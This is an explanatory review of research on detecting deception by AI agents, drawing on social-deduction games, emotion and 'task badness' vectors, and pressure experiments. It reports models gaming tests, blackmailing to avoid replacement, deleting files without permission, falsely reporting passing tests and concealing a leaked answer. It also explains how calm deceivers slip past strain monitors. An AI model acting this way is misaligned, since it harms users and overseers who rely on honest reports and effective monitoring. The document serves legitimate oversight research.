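Cui and colleagues also counted words in 12 categories. Wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty than villagers, but also slightly more expressing uncertainty, so neither a confident nor a hesitant style distinguished wolves from villagers.

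Emotional intensifiers were the category that best separated the two groups, with an AUROC of about 0.57. Nearly all of the difference came from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"). Without it, the gap fell from 0.139 to 0.002 weighted matches per 100 words. One wolf used it to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which comments on the evidence and shows no emotion. The word count also correlated at only 0.16 with the human ratings of emotional overload. A monitor that counts emotional words may therefore measure something quite different from the strain a human reader would notice.

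Villagers used more aggressive words than wolves did. A monitor that treated aggressive language as a sign of deception would therefore tend to rank villagers as slightly more suspicious than wolves (AUROC of about 0.44). This is probably because villagers win by attacking suspects, while wolves have more to lose by making enemies.

The wolves' style could be a reaction to accusations during the game. To hold the conversation constant, Cui and colleagues took 200 moments from real games and had six models write the next statement under three prompts: as a villager, as a wolf speaking like a villager, and as a wolf avoiding suspicion. Both wolf prompts produced more words of certainty, hedging and self-reference than the villager prompt. So being a wolf seems to affect how a model talks even when the preceding conversation is the same. But each wolf prompt changed both the model's identity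 and its goal, and human raters did not score these statements for strain.

Cui and colleagues also warn that a player's role doesn't establish that any given statement is a lie. Nobody checked whether individual statements were true, and wolves often have reason to state facts, while villagers can be wrong. The study compares the language of players who have a reason to deceive with the language of players who don't. That is useful for a monitor that has to pick out agents rather than individual statements, but it is weaker evidence about how lies differ from true statements.

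### How often judges suspect honest players

Cui and colleagues asked five language models to classify 240 statements by wolves and 240 by villagers. Before classifying each statement, the model saw two labelled examples from each role, all produced by the same model as the statement. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

When given examples, one judge, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, flagged 41% of the wolves' statements and about 20% of the villagers'. Without examples, it flagged 15% and 5%. Both results were better than chance, but the judge's precision would be very low where deceivers are rare. If it had the examples and judged one statement from each of 10,000 agents, ten of them deceivers, it would flag about four deceivers and nearly 2,000 honest agents.

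A judge has more evidence if it reads a whole game. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) ran 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o played all ten players, two of them mafia, and compared them with 28 games played by people. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, read the daytime conversation up to a given day, without the players' roles, and named two suspects.

| | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
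| Named at least one of the two mafia | 52% | 59% |
| Expected from random guessing | 38% | 40% |
| Named both mafia | 8% | 13% |
| Expected from random guessing | 2% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that language models deceive better than people. The gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance with so few games, and part of it comes from the slightly different odds of guessing correctly. The AI games were also much longer, averaging about 30,000 words against about 430 for the human games. The detector did better when it saw more days of play, which suggests, as Kao and colleagues argue, that the length did not overwhelm it. But the difference in length still makes the AI and human games hard to compare. The detector's accuracy also depends on the honest players, because it will do badly if they look guilty.

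The published figures imply that about 30% of the players the detector named in the AI games were mafia, compared with 20% for random guessing. It named about 30% of the mafia and 17% of the innocent players, so overall it was again more likely to name a mafia player than an innocent one.

Its explanations include a clear case of a strained honest agent, though. Several players voted against Ronny, an innocent player who defended himself and pointed to other suspects. The detector treated both the votes and his "defensive stance" as signs of guilt, which resembles Ekman's Othello error, and it missed one of the real mafia members. In another example, the detector suspected an innocent player partly for accusing and voting against a real mafia member.

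Players inside the game make similar mistakes. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 eight-player games of Werewolf in which agents judged each other's honesty after every statement. On average, 60% of observers flagged a wolf's statement as deceptive, and 50% flagged an ordinary villager's. The rate was 62% for the seer and about 61% for the doctor, who tries to protect one player each night. Across all the honest roles it was about 54%, so a flag was very weak evidence that the speaker was a wolf.

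The seer and the doctor often withhold what they know, because the wolves would kill them if they revealed their roles. Suspicion of the seer fell from 57% to 49% after the seer shared some results. Suspicion of the doctor averaged 62% after a failed protection and 54% after a successful one, compared with 53% for wolves. The greater suspicion of honest doctors who had failed is the closest result in these games to the original worry about honest agents under pressure, but it covers only one role.

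These figures should be read with caution because the paper's counts don't agree. The abstract mentions 7,320 statements, but the table of roles covers only 324. The agents also labelled their own statements as honest or deceptive, and villagers labelled 71% of theirs deceptive, nearly the same share as wolves (76%). In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), by contrast, wolves labelled at least 95% of their statements deceptive and villagers at most 7%. Such labels evidently depend on the models and the prompts.

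In *WOLF*, observers flagged 51% of the statements that speakers themselves labeled truthful and 40% of those they labeled outright fabrications. If the labels were reliable, this would mean observers flagged truthful statements more often than fabrications, but Agarwal and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in their text. They don't report how many honest players the group voted out. Villagers won only 10 of the 100 games.

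### Vague answers and ordinary behaviour

Impostors can often avoid telling a lie that anyone could check. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024. Google's Gemini labelled 91% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads without being strictly false. It labelled only 2% as false statements, fewer than 1% as concealing a relevant fact, and the rest as unclassifiable.

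Milkowski and Weninger give this example of equivocation: "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." An honest crewmate who had seen nothing could say the same thing. A monitor that flags vague statements may therefore be unable to catch impostors without also flagging honest players who are unsure.

Impostors and crewmates differed slightly in the kinds of statements they made. Nearly everything both groups said was a suggestion or request, such as a proposal to check a room. But 1.7% of impostors' statements asserted facts, for example in a denial or an explanation, compared with 0.5% of crewmates'. An assertion of fact therefore roughly tripled the odds that the speaker was an impostor, but more than 98% of impostors' statements contained none.

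Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. Game length could also explain the correlation, since longer games have room for more equivocation and more ejections. Equivocation did not help the impostors win. The paper doesn't report how many of the ejected players were innocent, but crews that ejected more players won more often, which suggests that many of the ejections were correct.

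Behaviour outside the conversation may matter more. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a three-dimensional version of *Among Us* in which agents could see, move and pretend to do chores. In their first experiment, crewmates won 105 of 192 matches, only seven by voting out all the impostors and the rest by finishing their chores.

In a second experiment with 12 models, the three that won most often as impostors faked chores 12.6 times per match, compared with 1.9 times for the three that won least often. The less successful models vouched for their own honesty more often. This suggests the best impostors are composed deceivers whose behaviour looks like everyone else's, so an anomaly-based monitor would have little to flag.

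However, that comparison rests on only six models. Across matches in the first experiment, faking chores had almost no correlation with winning (−0.07). Ahn and colleagues also caution that some of this behaviour may simply be competent play and may not measure a general ability to deceive.

Other agents may pay little attention to tone. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed days from 30 games of Werewolf after rewriting one speaker's statements to make the language simpler or richer, or more or less polite. The rewrites were meant to preserve the content and the speaker's certainty. In 4,335 replays, neither change affected how much the other players trusted the speaker. Making the language simpler or richer changed about four percentage points more of their votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but the difference was not statistically significant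 after correction for multiple tests.

In the scoring model, this suggests these agents give little weight to politeness or vocabulary. They may still react to signs of strain, which Li and colleagues did not test. All the players used the same DeepSeek model, and human checkers found that the most indirect rewrites usually changed the meaning. But the result makes it more likely that players in *WOLF* suspected the doctor because of what happened in the game than because of how the doctor spoke.

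### Do assigned roles resemble unprompted deception?

An agent playing a wolf in these games deceives because its instructions give it that role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone, since an actor who says false things on stage does not. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which a guard hides a security breach from the US president. The model's answer described the guard's posture and steady voice, as though it were writing fiction.

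The signs of strain that the human raters noticed may come from role-play. A model that knows it is a wolf may write the way wolves talk in the stories and game records it learned from, including their elaborate excuses. An agent that deceives a user for its own reasons has no such role to imitate and might look calmer. If so, deceivers look more strained in the games than they would when deceiving users, and the evidence against inversion is weaker than it seems.

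Role-play also makes it harder to define a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors that read a model's internal activity. They had models adopt characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Many of the detectors failed, and further tests showed that some responded to factors such as whether the model was following its instructions. A detector of this kind could treat a wolf that denies being a wolf, as its instructions require, very differently from an agent that secretly disobeys its user.

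Direct comparisons of instructed and unprompted deception also come from detectors that read internal activity, so they are only indirect evidence about how agents talk. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B in scenarios where it was either instructed to deceive or only given a reason to. The internal patterns for the two kinds of deception partly overlapped. Their similarity was about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated patterns would score about 0.01.

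Detectors trained on unprompted deception recognised instructed deception almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), while those trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.92 on unprompted deception. When Luikham trained detectors on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, they correctly labelled only 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of omissions. They labelled nearly all the honest answers correctly, so their errors were mostly missed deception.

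The gap was larger in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). A detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's unprompted lies and 2% of a 70-billion-parameter model's. The unprompted lies were subtle, so the paper doesn't treat these low rates as strong evidence that the detector is broken. But a composed deceiver would be expected to tell subtle lies, so the low rates are still a concern.

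More varied training examples may help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 163,016 transcripts, including some from deception games, because models rarely deceive without prompting. They labelled the transcripts by whether the model had said something it believed to be false, which avoids treating everything a wolf says as a lie. The detectors recognised agents' work on hidden side tasks with an AUROC of up to 0.987, though those agents were also following instructions. The detectors also caught publicly available models lying about politically sensitive topics under pressure, which is closer to unprompted deception.

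## Internal signs of strain in models that cheat

Besides training detectors on examples of deception, researchers can look for strain inside a model by measuring activity patterns that correspond to emotion concepts such as "desperate" or "calm". If one of these patterns rises before a model cheats, it could give a warning even when the transcript looks calm. Its usefulness depends on how often the pattern also rises in honest agents that are struggling.

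### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, which are called its internal activity. An emotion vector is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to an emotion concept. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how its researchers found such vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activity and identified the pattern for each emotion.

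To check the vectors, the researchers measured their activity across a large collection of other documents. Each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. They also wrote prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user says they took a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active. Since only the number changed, the vectors were responding to what the dose meant and not just to emotional words.

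Steering tests whether a vector affects what the model does. Researchers add some amount of the pattern to the model's activity while it works:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activity, v is the vector and α is the steering strength. A positive α raises the pattern and a negative α lowers it. When Anthropic's researchers offered the model pairs of tasks, it usually chose the one that activated more positive emotions. Steering with a positive emotion while the model read an option increased its preference for that option.

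None of this shows that the model feels anything. The vectors mostly reflect the emotional content of what the model is reading or about to write, not a lasting mood, and that emotion may belong to a character in a story.

### Cheating with and without outbursts

The researchers then gave the model coding tasks with requirements it could not meet honestly. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but did not work for lists in general. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. It fell once the shortcut passed.

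Steering with "desperate" increased cheating across a set of similar tasks, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Lowering "calm" also increased cheating, and the model's text was visibly agitated, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. Raising "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the text showed no emotion and the reasoning read as "composed and methodical". A monitor that checks transcripts for signs of agitation would probably miss those cases.

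These outputs look like the work of a composed deceiver, but the researchers produced that composure by raising the "desperate" vector directly, which may not have the same effects as the failures that normally raise it. The result shows that a model can cheat calmly while the vector is high, but it doesn't show how often models do so without steering.

A composed model can also cheat without intending to mislead anyone, and may even tell the user about the shortcut. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment with coding tasks that models could pass only by cheating. In 72 of 264 cheating episodes (27%), the model clearly explained to the user that the task's requirements conflicted. In the other episodes, the user may have been misled, but the lack of a clear explanation doesn't prove that the model planned to mislead them.

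In another of Anthropic's tests, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Raising "desperate" increased the rate, and raising "calm" reduced it.

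Lowering the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Anthropic interprets this as the model becoming bolder because it hesitated less. If so, nervousness restrains the model in this setting, and a monitor that treats it as a sign of misconduct has the relationship backwards. However, the experiment only tested the effect of lowering the vector, so it doesn't show that models that blackmail without steering are less nervous than models that don't.

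Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate increase led to more blackmail, but a large one led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

### Would the signal flag honest agents?

Anthropic suggests that developers track these vectors during training and use, and examine the model's output more closely if desperation or panic spikes. It argues that this could work better than a list of specific bad behaviours because desperation can arise in many situations, but many of those situations involve no bad behaviour.

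Some of Anthropic's examples are false alarms of this kind. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose when Claude noticed, deep into a coding session, that it was using up its token budget. It also rose in the blackmail test while the model was only reading the executive's pleading emails. An agent that answers letters from desperate customers could therefore trigger the monitor without being under any pressure itself.

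Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's safety and abilities, describes an agent whose command tool returned no output. The agent made 847 attempts, trying increasingly unusual workarounds, and wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose gradually over the run. At the end, the agent apologised for being unable to answer. It was honest but strained, and a monitor for desperation would probably have flagged it.

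The system card also reports that repeated failure was the only thing that consistently led the model to express negative emotion in ordinary use. A strain monitor would therefore probably flag mostly failing agents, so its value depends on how often it flags those that fail honestly.

The closest measurement is in *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a vector, similar to an emotion vector, for what they call task badness, the state of a task going badly. Three open models wrote stories about 50 everyday tasks that went well or badly, without emotional words or examples of cheating. The vector is the average activity on the bad stories minus the average on the good ones. When the researchers told a model how many times its code had failed, task badness rose with the number of failures and levelled off at around ten.

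They then studied runs in which Qwen3.6-27B, one of the three models, faced impossible coding tasks. It could report the problem or cheat, for example by editing tests it was told not to change. They compared 48 runs in which it cheated with 48 in which it did not. Over the ten turns before a cheat, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall strength of the model's activity. In the other runs it rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

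This rise separated cheating from non-cheating runs with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for nervous appearance in people. If the scores are normally distributed, a monitor that flagged 5% of honest runs would catch about 27% of cheating ones. The signal is useful, particularly because the honest agents also faced impossible tasks.

A fixed threshold would work much worse. Of the runs that didn't cheat, 73% reached at some point the level of task badness at which cheating runs cheated. Even if a monitor with its threshold at that level caught every cheat, a flag would raise the odds that a run had cheated by a factor of less than 1.4.

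The AUROC of 0.77 probably also overstates how well a live monitor would do. The researchers knew when each cheat happened and compared the turns just before it with matching turns in other runs. A live monitor has to check every turn, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

A monitor that measured strain only at the end of a run would rank Qwen's honest failures as more suspicious than its cheats, because cheating removed the cause of the strain. After Qwen tampered with the tests, task badness fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on solvable tasks, while runs that did not cheat ended at 5.6%. In GPT-OSS-20B, cheating runs on these tasks also ended with lower task badness than honest failures. Gemma-4-31B did not show the same fall, but its runs ended soon after the cheat.

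The warning before the cheat was also weaker in some models than in others. Gemma's task badness rose before it cheated on the impossible tasks, but less than Qwen's. In another test, GPT-OSS could call a forbidden function that returned the answer to a programming problem. Its task badness was higher in cheating runs than in successful ones, but did not distinguish cheats from honest failures. In the scoring model, a was large and b was close to zero.

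While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic researchers sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly designed tasks. This use doesn't depend on separating honest agents from deceptive ones. A false alarm does little harm, because a flag leads someone to check the task for flaws, not to suspect the agent.

### Emotion or situation?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may track the agent's situation, such as how many options it has left, rather than emotions. People describe hopeless situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters will also respond to hopeless situations. On this reading, the "desperate" vector falls after a cheat because the model now has a way forward. The monitor would then miss any part of the situation that has no counterpart among the 171 emotions.

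Peiris bases this argument mainly on the Mythos Preview system card, and mostly describes it accurately. In one example, the model tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The "desperate" vector rose as the model struggled, fell when it settled for a trivial special case, and spiked again when it doubted that this would work. Towards the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented a wrong proof. Peiris thinks a change of situation explains this better than emotion does, since the model had achieved nothing. But people are also satisfied with wrong answers when they believe them, so the example does little to show which explanation is right.

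The system card's findings on destructive actions are stronger evidence. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering the model with "peaceful" or "relaxed" made such actions more common and made the model less likely to stop and think first. Steering with frustration, paranoia, or non-emotional personality traits such as "perfectionist" had the opposite effect.

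The same pattern appeared without steering. Anthropic compared the moments before destructive actions with pauses to think in similar transcripts. On average, positive emotion vectors were more active before the destructive actions, and negative ones were less active. A distress monitor would therefore have scored the harmful runs as less suspicious on average. These actions were reckless but not necessarily deceptive, and Anthropic believes they are much rarer in the model's final version. Even so, the results suggest that a distress monitor could give some warning of reward hacking but make destructive actions look less suspicious.

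Anthropic calls the effect of positive emotions "somewhat unexpected" and suggests that negative emotions make the model ruminate, as they do people, which gives it time to consider the risks. This explains the caution but not why desperation would lead to cheating. Peiris argues that the model's situation explains both results, because a model with a clear path acts decisively and one with few options left resorts to extreme measures. That account is simpler, but it is flexible enough to fit many possible results after the fact.

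Two cover-ups in the system card would be a better test. In one, an early version of the model accidentally saw an answer that it had been instructed not to look up. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. The model was close to a composed deceiver here, and nobody had steered it or told it to deceive. Anthropic examined the episode with a tool that separates a model's activity into features, each linked to a concept, and found that features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active.

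The system card doesn't report the emotion vectors for either cover-up, and Peiris proposes measuring them. If they were flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss this kind of deceit.

Peiris overstates the evidence from steering. Peiris writes that steering a model towards "desperate" led to cheating with no visible signs of desperation, but Anthropic reported this only for some cases. Peiris also suggests that steering towards calm may change a model's tone but not what drives its behaviour. In Anthropic's experiments, however, steering with "calm" reduced both cheating and blackmail.

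*Breaking Bad* offers some support for both readings. On a task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of the task badness vector cut cheating to 39%, a larger drop than from subtracting desperation. This suggests that the state of the task matters more than the emotion. But when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues isolated the mood-related part of the task badness vector, it had an even stronger effect on its own.

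The moderate dose in that experiment was about ten times as large as the rise that naturally occurs before a cheat. Doubling it stopped the cheating completely, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported that tests had passed when they had just failed, and it no longer seemed able to recognise failure. Suppressing the signs of strain this strongly would leave users with a calm agent whose reports were false.

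The vector should cause false alarms whether it tracks desperation or the agent's situation. An honest agent that keeps failing is in much the same situation as an agent that is about to cheat, so the vector will rise in both.

### Pressure as a cause of deception

The best argument for monitoring for strain is that pressure causes misconduct, which would make strain more common among deceivers (k) than among honest agents (h).

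*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* tested the effect of pressure on cheating in 600 runs with five models, using impossible coding tasks and three levels of pressure. Pressure multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.76 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.07). That increase would raise a cheating rate from 40% to 54%. The interval starts just above 1, so the effect could be close to zero.

The same ratio connects k and h. If 30% of honest runs were under pressure, about 43% of cheating runs would be. If a monitor flagged every run under pressure, the odds of cheating among flagged runs would then be only about 1.4 times the odds among all runs, so pressure can cause cheating and still be a weak sign of it. In *Truthgate* (2026), coding agents often cheated early, and the number of consecutive failed tests before a cheat did not distinguish cheats from honest runs (AUROC 0.52).

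*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers deception more broadly. It tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings. The tasks included using tools and reporting the results, coding, and long jobs in which the facts changed. Each pair had a neutral version and one that added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. A response counted as deceptive only if the agent had seen the truth and then misrepresented it.

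Across all four conditions, the deception rate rose by an average of 42 percentage points, and it rose for every model on every kind of task. Pressure alone had a smaller effect than this average suggests, at least on the tool tasks. It increased deception in all nine models on those tasks, but it produced the lowest rate of the four conditions for all but the two DeepSeek models, which deceived in more than 70% of them under every condition. Incentives produced the highest tool-task rate for eight of the nine models.

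Models also responded very differently to pressure. On coding tasks under pressure, the deception rates of Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3-Flash differed by nearly 73 percentage points. Sonnet 5 must therefore have deceived in at least 73% of those tasks, compared with 22% of all neutral coding tasks. On the long jobs, DeepSeek V4-Flash deceived almost every time under pressure, and GPT 5.6-Sol about half the time. A monitor that gave pressure the same weight for every agent would work much better for some models than for others.

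An agent under pressure can still write a calm report, as one coding example shows. Claude Opus 5 was told that only completed work would count towards its score. It correctly diagnosed a fault in a program but did not fix it, then reported, "All tests passing. Workspace state verified and stable." The visible tests had passed, but they did not cover the fault. In the neutral version of the task, the agent said that it had not made the fix.

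Some of the added instructions are close to requests for a false report. In a cybersecurity task, an urgent message told the agent to complete the ticket promptly and "mark it as completed in the report", although the required check had not succeeded. An agent that complied may have been following instructions rather than acting out of desperation. Anthropic uses "pressure" in a similarly broad way when it describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". That pressure includes system prompts instructing the model to assert things it knows to be false.

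Adding more inducements sometimes reduced deception. Xu and colleagues started with tool tasks that offered Claude Opus 5 an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity in turn. Its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that several inducements together made the manipulation obvious.

*DECEPEVAL* changed the agents' instructions and did not measure signs of strain. It is good evidence that circumstances affect honesty, but it doesn't show that, under pressure, agents who deceive look more strained than agents who stay honest. Operators can observe many of these circumstances directly. They know whether they have threatened an agent with replacement, and they can check whether a tool is broken or a test is impossible. They can then remove the pressure or check the results more carefully without treating the agent's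 behaviour as evidence against it.

### Predicting deception before it happens

A monitor can also check internal activity for signs that a model is about to deceive, rather than for strain. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. Nobody told the agent to deceive, and it could either report the problem or hide it, perhaps by inventing the missing file. The researchers trained a detector on 1,500 runs, half of them honest, and tested it on 250 honest and 250 deceptive runs.

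The detector used only activity from before the step at which the agent first revealed what it would do. It predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.89, and did about as well (0.90) when the researchers also withheld the last seven steps before that point. The signal developed as the agent worked on the task, with AUROC rising from 0.51, close to chance, at the very start of a run to 0.80 after ten steps.

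The detector's false-positive rate is especially relevant because every honest agent in this test had met an obstacle, although nobody measured how strained the agents were. The published counts imply that the detector flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive runs (86%) and 48 of the 250 honest ones, a false-positive rate of 19%. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of deception by 4.5. About a third of the flags would be correct if one in ten obstructed agents went on to deceive, but fewer than 1% would be if one in a thousand did.

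This is much better than chance and is evidence that honest agents that run into trouble differ internally from those that are about to hide it. But the detector was trained on labelled examples of one model on five kinds of task, so it may not work as well elsewhere. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels, which describe what the agents did, don't establish that an agent intended to deceive.

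The researchers also steered every flagged run towards honesty. Of the 216 that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest. Of the 48 flagged by mistake, 35 stayed honest and 13 became deceptive.
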